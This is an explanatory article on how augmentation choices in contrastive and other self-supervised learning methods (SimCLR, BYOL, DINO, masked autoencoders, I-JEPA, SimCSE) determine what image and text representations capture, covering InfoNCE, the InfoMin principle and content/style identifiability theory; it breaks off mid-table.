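# How augmentation choices shape what contrastive and self-supervised representations capture

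## How contrastive learning works and what an augmentation is

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. It is a form of self-supervised learning, which takes its training signal from the data rather than from human annotation. The network, called an encoder, turns an input such as a photograph into a list of numbers called a representation, which other programs can use to classify the photograph or search for similar ones. During training, the encoder receives two randomly altered copies of each photograph. The training procedure adjusts the encoder until the two copies get similar representations and copies of different photographs get dissimilar ones.

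An augmentation is a random alteration of an input, such as cropping, flipping, blurring or changing the colours. Each altered copy is a view. Two views of the same input form a positive pair, and a view of a different input is a negative. Statisticians worked with pairs of views long before self-supervised learning, but their views usually came from separate instruments. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) gives the example of a person talking while sensors track the tongue and lips and a microphone records the sound. Whatever the two recordings share is information about the speaker. In self-supervised learning, a program makes both views from one sample, so what they share depends partly on the choice of augmentations.

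### One photograph through SimCLR

The standard example is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues at Google presented in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). They built it mostly from existing parts. Suppose the photograph shows a dog on a lawn.

SimCLR picks a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the picture, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels and mirrors it half the time. With probability 0.8 it then shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue by random amounts, and with probability 0.2 it removes all colour. Half the time it also blurs the result. It repeats the process on the original picture with new random draws to make a second view. For a photo of a dog, one view might be a greenish close-up of the muzzle and the other the whole scene in grey. In some pairs one crop contains the other, and in others the crops lie side by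 side, so the encoder has to learn to match part of a scene to the whole and to adjacent parts.

Both views go through the same encoder, by default a ResNet-50 (a standard image network with 50 layers), which turns each view into a list of 2,048 numbers. This list, $h$, is the representation. A second, much smaller network, the projection head, turns $h$ into a list of 128 numbers, $z$. SimCLR computes its loss, the number that training tries to make small, from $z$.

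The negatives come from the rest of the batch and need no labeling. A batch of 4,096 photographs yields 8,192 views, and each view has one positive partner and 8,190 negatives. Nobody checks whether the negatives show something different, so if two photographs show different dogs on different lawns, the views of one are still negatives for the views of the other.

When training ends, SimCLR discards the projection head and keeps the encoder. Although the loss is applied to the head's output, $z$, a classifier is more than 10 percentage points more accurate when it uses the encoder's output, $h$. Chen and colleagues conjectured that training for agreement makes the head discard whatever the augmentations change, which lets the layer before it keep more information. To test this, they added rotation to the training augmentations, then trained small networks to predict which of four rotations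 had been applied to an image. The networks were right 67.6% of the time from $h$ but only 25.6% of the time from $z$, which is about chance.

To find out what the encoder has learned, researchers usually fit a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, feed it labelled images and train a linear classifier on the representations, commonly to identify the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. SimCLR's ResNet-50 reached 69.3% accuracy on this test. A version four times as wide reached 76.5%, matching an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the labels from the start. A linear classifier computes only weighted sums of the numbers in a representation, so a high score means that the information is present in a form that such a sum can extract. A low score may mean that the information is missing or that it is present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

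### The loss, worked once

SimCLR's loss is a version of InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss. It depends only on how similar the outputs for different views are. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Write $s^+$ for the similarity of a view to its positive and $s^-_k$ for its similarity to the $k$-th negative. Then

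$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(s^+/\tau)}{\exp(s^+/\tau) + \sum_k \exp(s^-_k/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The fraction works like a probability, the share of a bet that falls on the true partner when all the candidates stand in a line.

Take a positive similarity of 0.9, three negatives at 0.1 each and a temperature of 0.5. The positive contributes $\exp(1.8) \approx 6.05$ and each negative $\exp(0.2) \approx 1.22$. The fraction is $6.05/(6.05 + 3.66) \approx 0.62$, and the loss is $-\log 0.62 \approx 0.47$. Changing one thing at a time gives:

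| Change to the example | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Positive rises to 1.0 | 0.40 |
| All three negatives fall to −0.1 | 0.34 |
| One negative rises to 0.8 | 0.80 |
| All four similarities equal 1 | 1.39 |
| 8,190 negatives at 0.1 instead of three | 7.41 |
| Temperature falls to 0.1 | 0.001 |

The encoder can lower the loss by pulling the positive closer or by pushing the negatives away. The gradient weights each negative by its share of the sum, so in the row where one negative has a similarity of 0.8, that negative gets about four times the push of each of the other two. Most of the push therefore goes into separating photographs that the encoder currently confuses.

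The last two rows show why the loss alone is a poor measure of an encoder's quality. Adding negatives raises the loss and lowering the temperature reduces it, even when the encoder is unchanged. Higher matching accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a better representation either. With a temperature of 0.05, Chen and colleagues' encoder picked the right partner 90.5% of the time and scored 59.7% on the linear probe. At 0.1, its matching accuracy fell to 87.8%, but its probe score rose to 64.4%.

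### Two pressures, and collapse

The pull and the push have names. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, call them alignment and uniformity. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a list of numbers, so one can picture every output as a point on a sphere of radius 1. Alignment is the average distance between the two points of a positive pair, $\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{\alpha}$ (with $\alpha$ usually 2), and smaller is better. Uniformity measures how evenly all the points cover the sphere:

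$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}\right]$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are independent draws from the data and $t$ is a positive constant. Points that are close together make the exponential large, so a smaller value is again better.

Wang and Isola proved that as the number of negatives grows without limit, InfoNCE (minus a constant that depends only on that number) approaches a sum of two terms. Perfect alignment minimises one term, and a perfectly even spread over the sphere, if one is possible, minimises the other. No encoder can achieve both with a finite set of photographs, so training settles on a compromise. This is because perfect alignment puts all views of a photograph on a single point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere.

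An encoder can align positives perfectly by ignoring its input and always outputting the same numbers, but it is then useless. This failure is called collapse, and InfoNCE penalises it. In the worked example, collapse is the row where all four similarities equal 1, and the loss of 1.39 is $\log 4$, the score for guessing blindly among four candidates. Wang and Isola produced collapse on purpose by training encoders directly on weighted sums of their two measures. When alignment had far more weight than uniformity, every image landed on the same point. They also took a mediocre contrastive encoder and continued training it on only one measure. That measure improved, but classification accuracy fell. Continuing the training on both measures raised accuracy.

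The two measures capture most, though perhaps not all, of what InfoNCE does. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, an encoder trained directly on them reached 74.6% accuracy, against 72.8% for the best purely contrastive encoder. When the training data was sentences from books and the probe classified film reviews as positive or negative, the contrastive encoder did better, with 77.5% against 73.8%.

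### Methods without negatives

Negatives are one of several defences against collapse. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (BYOL; Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) trains one network to predict, through a small extra predictor, what a second network outputs for the other view. The second network's weights are a slow-moving average of the first's. Accuracy was 72.5% with both parts, 0.3% without the slow-moving network and 0.2% without the predictor, where guessing gives 0.1%. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduces DINO, which also has a slow-moving "teacher" and adjusts the teacher's outputs in two ways. Subtracting their running average stops any one output from dominating, and sharpening them stops them from all becoming equal. Barlow Twins and VICReg build the defence into the loss. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues,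 2021) measures across a batch how each output number for one view correlates with each output number for the other, then pushes matching numbers towards a correlation of 1 and all other pairs towards 0. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) pulls the two views together, requires every output number to vary by at least a set amount across the batch, and penalises correlations between the numbers so that they do not all carry the same information.

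It is not fully clear why BYOL works. An encoder that gave the same output for every image would satisfy its loss perfectly, and Bardes and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody properly understood how such methods avoid this. Grill and colleagues suspected that the predictor has to stay close to the best possible one throughout training. As evidence, they removed the slow-moving network, made the predictor learn faster, and still got 66.5%. *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) argues instead that the average of all the outputs has to stay small. When DINO ran without its subtraction step, that average grew rapidly and the encoder collapsed.

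All of these are joint-embedding methods, which train the representations of two views to agree. They prevent collapse in very different ways but use nearly the same augmentations. BYOL adopted SimCLR's set with small additions, and Barlow Twins and DINO then took theirs from BYOL.

### Predicting what is missing

Masked prediction instead trains the network to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut an image into small square patches, hide a random 75% of them and show the encoder only the rest. A second network, the decoder, predicts the missing pixels, and the loss is the squared error on the hidden patches. The share has to be this high because images are repetitive. If only a few patches were missing, the network could fill them in by extending nearby lines and textures, without representing what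 the picture shows. Collapse is not a concern because the target is the picture itself, which a constant output would reconstruct badly.

I-JEPA sits between the two approaches. It hides parts of the image but predicts their representations instead of their pixels. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), one encoder processes a large block of the image, and a predictor receives its output and the positions of four smaller blocks cut out of that large block. The predictor must output what a slow-moving copy of the encoder computes for those four blocks when it has the whole image. This is meant to let the representation leave out unpredictable detail, such as the exact position of every blade of grass, which the network would have to model if it predicted pixels. However, predicting representations makes collapse possible again, and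 I-JEPA avoids it much as BYOL does, by keeping the two sides unequal.

Masked methods also use augmentation, since hiding patches randomly alters the input, but they use it for a different purpose. A joint-embedding method trains the network to ignore the differences between two views, while a masked method trains it to predict one part of the image from another. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes I-JEPA's kind of learning as directional, from the visible part to the hidden part, whereas the older methods compare two views symmetrically.

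### Invariance, equivariance and shortcuts

An encoder $f$ ignores a transformation $T$ if its representation is invariant to $T$, meaning that applying $T$ to the input doesn't change the representation, $f(Tx) = f(x)$. If the dog photograph gets the same 2,048 numbers before and after a shift towards green, the encoder is invariant to that shift. A representation is equivariant if it changes in a predictable way, $f(Tx) = M_T f(x)$, where the operation $M_T$ depends on the transformation but not on the photograph. For example, if two of the numbers gave the position of the dog's nose, moving the picture 20 pixels to the right would add 20 to one of them, as it would for any other dog. The equivariant representation keeps the nose's position, which a representation invariant to such movements would lose.

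Real encoders are often neither invariant nor equivariant. SimCLR's $h$ was not invariant to rotation, since a small network could predict an image's rotation from it two-thirds of the time. This result alone does not show that $h$ is equivariant, because $h$ might encode rotation differently for each image.

A shortcut is a feature that works on the training data but fails when conditions change. Colour is the classic example in contrastive learning. Two crops of one photograph tend to have a similar mix of colours, and the mix differs between photographs, so an encoder can match most crops by comparing their colour histograms, without detecting the objects in them. Such an encoder would score well in training but fail to match a daytime photograph of a dog with one of the same dog at dusk. Chen and colleagues added strong colour changes to SimCLR largely to prevent this.

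Closing off a shortcut does not determine what the encoder learns instead. InfoNCE contains only similarities, with no term for dogs, grass, texture or shape. Any feature that survives both sets of random alterations and differs between photographs will lower the loss. For the dog on the lawn, that could be the breed, the pose, the pattern of the grass or a faint trace left by the camera. The augmentations do not obviously favour the useful features. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, point out that cropping, colour jitter and blur seem to have nothing to do with recognising objects. Converting images to grey and evening out the local contrast gives an invariance to colour jitter without any training, but the result is not particularly useful for recognition. Yet encoders trained with these same augmentations come close to the accuracy of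 networks trained on labels. This leaves open what determines which of the many possible features the encoder learns.

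## Choosing which changes the encoder should ignore

Augmentations influence what an encoder learns, and they are among the easiest influences to control. Whoever sets up a training run chooses which transformations to apply and how strongly. An experiment that Chen and colleagues ran while building SimCLR strongly influenced the usual choices for photographs.

### Why cropping needs colour distortion

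Chen and colleagues compared seven transformations, alone and in pairs: cropping, colour distortion, noise, blur, rotation, cutout (which blanks out part of the image) and Sobel filtering (which leaves only edges). ImageNet photographs differ in size, so the training program has to crop and resize them, which makes it hard to isolate the effects of the other transformations. The researchers therefore cropped and resized every image first, then applied the transformations under test to one copy and left the other unchanged. Training this way lowers accuracy, so the results are useful only for comparing transformations with each other.

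| Transformation | Linear-probe accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy when applied after a crop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 33.1 | – |
| Cutout | 25.6 | 33.9 |
| Colour distortion | 18.8 | 56.3 |
| Noise | 9.8 | 39.9 |
| Sobel filtering | 4.0 | 46.0 |
| Blur | 2.6 | 35.0 |
| Rotation | 2.6 | 30.2 |

No single transformation produced good representations, even though the encoder learned to match two views of the same image almost perfectly. Cropping with colour distortion was the best pair, by about 10 percentage points of accuracy, and the order hardly mattered (accuracy was 55.8% with colour distortion first).

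Chen and colleagues attributed this to the colour-histogram shortcut. They plotted how many pixels had each intensity in several crops of two photographs. Crops of the same photograph had similar histograms before colour distortion but not after it. The plots show only that the encoder could have used the shortcut, and Chen and colleagues offered the explanation as a conjecture. The table is consistent with it, however, since the second-best augmentation to combine with cropping is Sobel filtering, which also makes one copy's histogram useless for finding the other.

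The strength of an augmentation also matters. With normal two-sided training, raising colour distortion from one eighth of SimCLR's default strength to the full default increased accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, and adding blur increased it to 64.5%. The same increase in colour distortion lowered the accuracy of a supervised network from 77.0% to 75.7%. AutoAugment, a set of augmentations found by automated search for supervised training, gave the supervised network its best accuracy (77.1%) but gave SimCLR only 61.1%. Augmentations that work well for supervised training are therefore a poor guide to what works for contrastive training. A likely reason is that a supervised network can learn from the labels that colour is irrelevant, whereas a contrastive encoder can learn this only from the augmentations.

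### Sharing what the task needs and little else

The histogram result suggests that augmentations should generally disrupt easily learned features that both views share. But colour is a nuisance only if the task doesn't depend on it. In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) turned this into the InfoMin principle, which holds that good views share the information the task needs and as little else as possible.

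Their formal version uses mutual information. $I(a;b)$ is the amount that seeing $a$ tells you, on average, about $b$, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. Let $x$ be the photograph, $y$ the label that the eventual task has to predict, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the two views. The best views are then

$$(v_1^*, v_2^*) = \arg\min_{v_1, v_2} I(v_1; v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y)$$

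The constraint means that each view, on its own, keeps everything the photograph reveals about the label. (This is stricter than practice requires, since some augmentations help even though they destroy labels.)

Suppose the task is to name a dog's breed from photographs that always reveal it. If there are eight equally common breeds, the label carries 3 bits. If the grass comes in four equally common shades unrelated to breed, its shade carries another 2 bits. Two crops of a photograph that each show the dog and some grass then share 5 bits, 2 of which are useless for the task. If colour distortion scrambles the shade of the grass, the views share only the 3 bits about breed, and the encoder can match them only by breed. If the distortion also makes a chocolate-coloured breed look like a black one, the views share less than 3 bits, and training no longer pushes the encoder to distinguish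 those two breeds.

The minimum can't be lower than $I(x;y)$, and the proof is short. Because $v_1$ already holds everything about the label, $v_2$ adds nothing, so $I(y; v_2 \mid v_1) = 0$. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

$$I(v_1; v_2) = I(v_2; v_1, y) = I(v_2; y) + I(v_1; v_2 \mid y) \geq I(x; y)$$

At the minimum, $I(v_1; v_2 \mid y)$ is zero, meaning the views share no information beyond the label. Photographs of two unrelated dogs of the same breed come close to this. Two augmented versions of one photograph usually don't, because they also share the particular dog, the pose and the lawn.

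Nobody can compute the mutual information between two photographs exactly, so Tian and colleagues estimated it from the InfoNCE loss. With $K$ candidates to choose from, $\log K$ minus the average loss is a lower bound on $I(v_1;v_2)$. If the average loss were 0.47 with four candidates, as in the earlier example, the bound would be $1.39 - 0.47 = 0.92$ in natural-log units, or about 1.3 bits. The bound can't exceed $\log K$, and it depends on the network, so it can rank sets of views only when the rest of the training set-up stays fixed.

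### Finding the right strength

If InfoMin is right, strengthening augmentations should first raise accuracy, as the views lose useless shared information, and then lower it, as they lose information the task needs. Tian and colleagues found this inverted U in several experiments. In one, they took two 64-by-64-pixel patches from the same high-resolution photograph as the views and increased the offset between them from 64 to 384 pixels. Accuracy on two sets of small labelled images peaked at an offset of 128 pixels. Closer patches share texture and lighting, while patches far apart may show different things.

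Tian and colleagues found the same rise and fall in accuracy with ordinary augmentations on ImageNet. The best lower limit on crop size was 20% of the image, and SimCLR's limit of 8% could lower accuracy by more than a point. The best strength for colour distortion was SimCLR's default. Chen and colleagues had stopped their sweep at that value, so they saw accuracy only rise. Tian and colleagues tried up to two and a half times that strength and saw accuracy fall.

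They also used the principle to build a stronger set of augmentations, adding randomly chosen image operations and a branch that shuffles pieces of the image like a jigsaw. It reached 73.0% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, against SimCLR's 69.3%. MoCo v2, a closely related contrastive method, reached 71.1% with the same network and length of training, and is a fairer comparison because not all of the gain over SimCLR comes from the views.

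The amount of information two views share is not enough to tell you whether an augmentation is a good choice, as an experiment by Tian and colleagues shows. They blurred an image to make one view and used the detail that the blur removed as the other. The estimated mutual information between the views was highest at a blur width of 0.7 and fell with either more or less blur. Accuracy also fell with less blur, but with more blur it rose to a peak at a width of 1.0 before falling. Equal reductions in mutual information can remove different information, so you need to know what an augmentation removes and whether the task needs it.

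### The task has to be known

The main difficulty with InfoMin is that its constraint contains the label $y$, and people use self-supervised learning largely because they have few labels or have not settled on a task. To test what happens without labels, Tian and colleagues trained a small network to recolour images so that the resulting colour channels, used as views, would share as little information as possible. For ordinary red-green-blue images, the learned views gave 82.4% accuracy, against 81.5% for the raw channels, and results varied a lot between runs. For images whose channels separate brightness from colour, recolouring lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 84.3%. The network had usually removed too much information. When Tian and colleagues also gave it 5,000 labelled images and a penalty for destroying label information, accuracy rose to 86.0% for the red-green-blue images and 87.0%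 for the others.

*What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* uses videos of a handwritten digit drifting across a photograph to show how much the best choice of views depends on the task. One view is a run of ten frames. The other is a single image built to share only chosen factors with a later frame. Linear probes then test for the digit, the background and the digit's position. Digits and backgrounds each have ten classes, so guessing either one gives an error of about 90%.

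| What the views share | Digit error (%) | Background error (%) | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9 | 87.6 | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |

When the views share one factor, the encoder learns that factor, as InfoMin predicts. In the last row, the views share everything the three tasks need, yet the encoder does little better than chance on digits, apparently because the background is an easier way to match the views. This is a problem for the theory, because the InfoMin proof assumes that the encoder keeps all the information the views share and nothing else. In the last row it keeps only part of the shared information, and in the row where the views share only position, it also learns something about the digit, which they do not share. So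 preserving a feature in both views lets the encoder learn it but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Plant identification is one task where colour and fine texture matter. Moummad, Zaher and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, trained SimCLR with a small network on 213,550 photographs of 4,271 plant species, then identified each test photograph from the labels of its nearest neighbours. With only crops and flips, accuracy was 3.70%. Adding DINO's set of colour jitter, greyscale, blur and solarisation (inverting the bright pixels) raised it to 9.70%. Leaving out solarisation gave 9.96%. The best set, at 10.35%, also dropped greyscale and blur, and added posterisation (reducing the number of colour levels) and affine changes such as rotation and shearing. Putting greyscale back into that set lowered accuracy to 9.83%, and putting blur back lowered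 it to 8.76%.

Moummad and colleagues found that the standard augmentations more than doubled plant recognition accuracy over plain crops and flips, and that adapting them to plants added about two thirds of a percentage point. Their conclusion that the standard set harms plant recognition is therefore stronger than their results support. Every successful set included colour jitter, even though colour helps to tell species apart.

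Medical images often need weaker augmentations too. Idris, Mohammed and Fanijo (2025) found in *Stronger is not better* that the usual strong augmentations do not always help an encoder later used for medical image segmentation, and that other augmentations worked better.

In *Mitigating Spurious Invariance in Contrastive Learning* (2026), which compares three levels of augmentation strength, an ordinary contrastive encoder for medical images did worse as the strength rose. The paper's proposed encoder instead outputs a range of values for each view, and that range widened as the augmentations got stronger. One encoder may also have to serve tasks that require opposite invariances, in which case no single strength suits all of them.

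### A procedure for scientific images

Most people can guess what a colour shift does to a photograph of a dog. It is much harder to guess what a mirror flip does to the output of a scientific instrument. Kazimi and Sandfeld (2026), in *Physics-Aligned Self-Supervised Learning for Scientific Imaging*, propose a procedure for such cases, which they tried on two kinds of electron-microscope data. The first was ordinary microscope images, which the network had to sort into ten classes such as nanowires and powders. The second was simulated diffraction patterns, the arrangements of bright spots that appear when a crystal scatters an electron beam. There the task was to work out which way the crystal was facing. The procedure has six steps:

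1. Write down how the instrument forms its signal from the sample.
2. List candidate transformations, starting with the usual ones for photographs and adding any that are specific to the instrument.
3. Keep a candidate if it commutes with the measurement or models an acquisition parameter, and drop it otherwise.
4. Pretrain briefly and check the geometry of the representations, for example how many directions they use and how evenly they spread out.
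5. Add or remove one transformation at a time and compare the results.
6. Revise the set, and only then pay for the full training.

The third step, which applies two tests to each transformation, matters most. A transformation passes the first test if it commutes with the measurement, meaning that changing the sample and then measuring it gives the same result as measuring it and then changing the image. Rotation passes because turning a slice of tissue by 90 degrees under the microscope turns the image by 90 degrees. A transformation passes the second test if it reproduces variation in an acquisition parameter, which is a setting or condition of the instrument that varies between recordings. In diffraction, the camera length changes the scale of the pattern and the beam can be slightly off its axis, so Kazimi and Sandfeld rescaled patterns by up to 8% and simulated tilts of up to 4 degrees.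 Solarisation fails both tests because no change to the sample or the microscope inverts only the bright pixels.

Commuting alone does not make a rotation safe, because turning a crystal turns its diffraction pattern but also changes the orientation that the network has to report. The test therefore also requires the rotation to leave the crystal looking the same. The crystal in these simulations, a lithium nickel oxide, has no 90-degree symmetry, so a 90-degree rotation fails the test. Kazimi and Sandfeld used it anyway, and cite their one-at-a-time comparison as evidence that it does no harm. But that comparison covered the classification of microscope images, not diffraction.

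### What five methods gained

Kazimi and Sandfeld pretrained encoders with five methods, once with the usual augmentations and once with the physics-aligned set. They then fine-tuned each encoder, continuing to train all its weights on labelled data. For the microscope images, they also fitted linear probes to the frozen encoders. DINOv2 is a later version of DINO, and VICRegL is a version of VICReg that also matches local parts of the image. Each cell gives the result with the usual set first, then the result with the physics-aligned set.

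| Method | Microscopy accuracy, fine-tuned (%) | Microscopy accuracy, linear probe (%) | Orientation error, fine-tuned (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 66.6 | – | 10.01 |
| DINOv2 | 66.7 → 76.7 | 43.0 → 43.0 | 9.85 → 5.60 |
| VICRegL | 69.8 → 73.4 | 76.2 → 77.2 | 9.53 → 7.05 |
| SimCLR | 89.7 → 89.4 | 72.5 → 73.1 | 11.06 → 9.35 |
| I-JEPA | 72.3 → 73.4 | 41.1 → 41.0 | 11.49 → 10.72 |
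| Masked autoencoder (MAE) | 67.3 → 79.1 | 57.0 → 58.6 | 1.86 → 1.75 |

For crystal orientation, the results mostly follow from the training objectives. A mirror-flipped pattern can belong to a different orientation. DINOv2, VICRegL and SimCLR are trained to make representations of different views agree, so flips train them to discard information the task needs. All three improved when Kazimi and Sandfeld removed the flips and added the instrument's own variations. The masked autoencoder is trained to reconstruct hidden patches. If an image is flipped before masking, the pixels to reconstruct are flipped too, so ignoring the flip doesn't help the network reconstruct them. The masked autoencoder's error stayed near 2 degrees with either set of augmentations, far below the others. For this task, changing the objective helped much more than changing the augmentations.

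The microscopy results are harder to interpret. The masked autoencoder's gain of almost 12 points is mostly noise, because its accuracy with the usual augmentations varied by about 13 points between runs, and in one of the three runs the usual augmentations did better by 5.4 points. SimCLR's accuracy didn't change, although it trains for agreement just as DINOv2 does. Kazimi and Sandfeld suggest that SimCLR's negatives already keep its representations spread out, so better augmentations have less to fix.

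The starting sets may also explain part of the difference. Each method began with the augmentations from its own original paper, which included solarisation for DINOv2 and VICRegL but not for SimCLR. Keeping solarisation in the best set for DINOv2 cut accuracy from 80.4% to 72.8%. The physics-aligned set also used milder crops, with a lower limit of 20% of the image for microscopy and 40% for diffraction, compared with the 8% the contrastive methods started from. Some of the improvement may therefore come from milder cropping and have little to do with physics.

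The one-at-a-time comparison, which used DINOv2 on the microscope images, supports the same conclusion. Adding brightness and contrast jitter, a standard augmentation for photographs, to the usual set raised accuracy from 66.7% to 77.3%, slightly above the 76.7% from the core of the physics-aligned set. Adding 90-degree rotation to the usual set lowered accuracy to 57.8%, but adding it to the physics-aligned core gave the highest accuracy, 80.4%. Kazimi and Sandfeld attribute the drop to rotation combining badly with the flips and solarisation in the usual set. Because a transformation can lower accuracy in one set and raise it in another, the fifth step is only reliable when you run it on the set you intend to use.

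The quick check in the fourth step was less dependable and could have led someone to reject the better augmentation set. For VICRegL on microscopy, fine-tuned accuracy rose under the physics-aligned set even though the number of directions in use fell from about 383 to 299. For DINOv2, fine-tuned accuracy rose by 10 points while nearest-neighbour accuracy on the frozen representations fell from 55% to 50%.

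Kazimi and Sandfeld also pretrained every encoder on little data. To make so many runs feasible, they used 10,000 images for each kind of data, though the microscopy collection holds more than 500,000. DINOv2 was close to collapse on the microscope images, with over 90% of the variation in its representations lying along a single direction with either set of augmentations. Its large gains may partly reflect how badly the first attempt went, and a well-trained encoder might gain less.

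### Dropout as an augmentation for text

Text has no obvious counterpart to a colour shift, since deleting or replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) leaves the words unchanged and passes each sentence through a pretrained language model twice, with different dropout each time. Dropout switches off a random selection of values inside the network, so the two representations differ slightly. The resulting similarity scores had a correlation of 82.5 (out of 100) with human ratings, compared with 77.8 when the researchers also cropped 10% of the sentence and 75.9 when they deleted one word. Using the same dropout pattern for both copies, which makes the views identical, gave 43.6. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak, 2025) found that a different kind of crop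 worked better than dropout. The two views were two-sentence passages from the same scientific abstract, so the encoder had to match them by topic. With the same training set-up for both, cropping beat dropout on 16 of 19 tasks and averaged 51.8% against 46.9%. The original SimCSE model still scored higher on the three sentence-similarity tasks, but it also beat González-Márquez and colleagues' own dropout-trained model there by a wide margin, so they suspect that its lead comes from other training choices, not dropout.

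## Predicting which information survives when views share content but not style

Another theory, unlike InfoMin, needs no label. It treats an image as generated from hidden variables, such as an object's shape, position and colour, and uses which of these the augmentations change to predict what an encoder will keep. Its central theorem comes from *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021).

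### The model and the theorem

Suppose a list of numbers $z$ determines each image through a fixed map $f$, much as a graphics program turns a description of a scene into a picture. The list has two parts, content $c$ and style $s$. An augmentation gives some or all of the style variables new values and leaves the content exactly as it was:

$$x = f(c, s), \qquad \tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$$

The encoder $g$ outputs one number between 0 and 1 for each content variable. Training minimises

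$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\|^2 - H(g(x))$$

The first term is alignment, and $H$ is the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when they spread evenly over the available space. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that any smooth encoder that minimises this loss satisfies $g(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. The representation therefore holds all the information about content, and only the information about style that can be inferred from content.

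Wang and Isola's result implies that the theorem describes training with InfoNCE in the limit of many negatives. The theorem is more loosely connected to Barlow Twins, and whether it extends to BYOL is an open question.

The proof needs these assumptions:

| Assumption | What it does |
|---|---|
| The map $f$ is smooth and invertible | Makes it possible to recover every hidden variable from the image |
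| The hidden variables have a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere | Stops one variable from completely fixing another |
| Augmentation never alters content | Lets the two views agree perfectly without losing any content |
| Each style variable sometimes changes, and can move to any nearby value | Exposes any output that depends on style |
| The encoder has as many outputs as there are content variables | Leaves room for all the content and no spare room for style |
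| Data are unlimited and training reaches the lowest possible loss | Lets the proof work from the properties of the minimum |

The fourth assumption fails if an augmentation always raises hue and brightness by the same amount, because the difference between them survives and the encoder can use it. The variables don't have to be independent, though, and content may even cause style, as when an animal's species influences its colour.

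### Why style goes and content stays

An encoder with perfect alignment can't depend on any style variable. Suppose hue is a style variable and the encoder's output rises with hue at some point in its range. The augmentation will sometimes put one view slightly below that point and the other slightly above it. The encoder then gives the two views different outputs, so alignment isn't perfect.

The entropy term rules out collapse. Entropy reaches its maximum, 0, only when the outputs fill the box of possible values evenly. An encoder can do this using content alone, by replacing the first content variable with its percentile, the second with its percentile among images that share the first, and so on. The lowest possible loss is therefore 0, and the outputs of any encoder that reaches it must fill the box evenly and not depend on style. A smooth function of content that fills the box evenly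 can't give two different contents the same output, so it is invertible.

### An example with shape, position and hue

Let shape, position and hue each be a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, independent of the others. As a simplification, let cropping replace the position with a fresh random value. Under cropping alone, shape and hue are content and position is style, so the encoder has two outputs. Four possible encoders compare as follows:

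| The two outputs | Alignment term | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and hue $u$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape and position | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Shape and $4u(1-u)$, which confuses hue 0.2 with hue 0.8 | 0 | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| Shape, twice | 0 | −∞ | ∞ |

Now add colour jitter that also replaces the hue. Only shape is content, and the encoder should have one output. If it still has two, outputting shape and hue costs 0.17, while repeating shape costs infinitely much, so the encoder does better by filling the spare output with style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues saw this in simulations: encoders with too many outputs picked up style, and encoders with too few learned a mixture of the content. (Which features win in that case depends on more than the split into content and style.)

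"Content" here means whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, whether or not it is meaningful or useful. A watermark that appears on only some photographs and survives every crop and colour change is content, just as a dog's breed is. A watermark that is identical on every photograph is harmless, because it can't help to tell them apart. Whoever picks the augmentations therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, what counts as content, and von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that this matters especially in medical imaging.

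### What "up to an invertible mapping" leaves open

The function $h$ can mix the content variables. In *Variance Fingerprints*, Smith (2026) compares an encoder that outputs an object's horizontal and vertical position with one that outputs their sum and difference. Both outputs hold the same information, so the theorem doesn't distinguish between them. Smith proves that, under further assumptions, augmentations can separate such factors if each image gets its own recorded augmentation strengths and the factors respond differently to those strengths. The image experiments rely on transformations aimed at factors Smith already knew.

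The function $h$ can also be nonlinear, so a linear probe may miss content that the encoder has kept. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) studies when contrastive training preserves the distances between hidden variables. If only some of these variables differ within positive pairs, as happens when content stays fixed, an encoder that distorts distances can reach a lower loss than any encoder that preserves them.

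### When content causes style

Von Kügelgen and colleagues first tested the theorem on simulated data with five content and five style variables. They trained encoders with InfoNCE, then predicted each kind of variable from the representation. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Simulated data | Content | Style |
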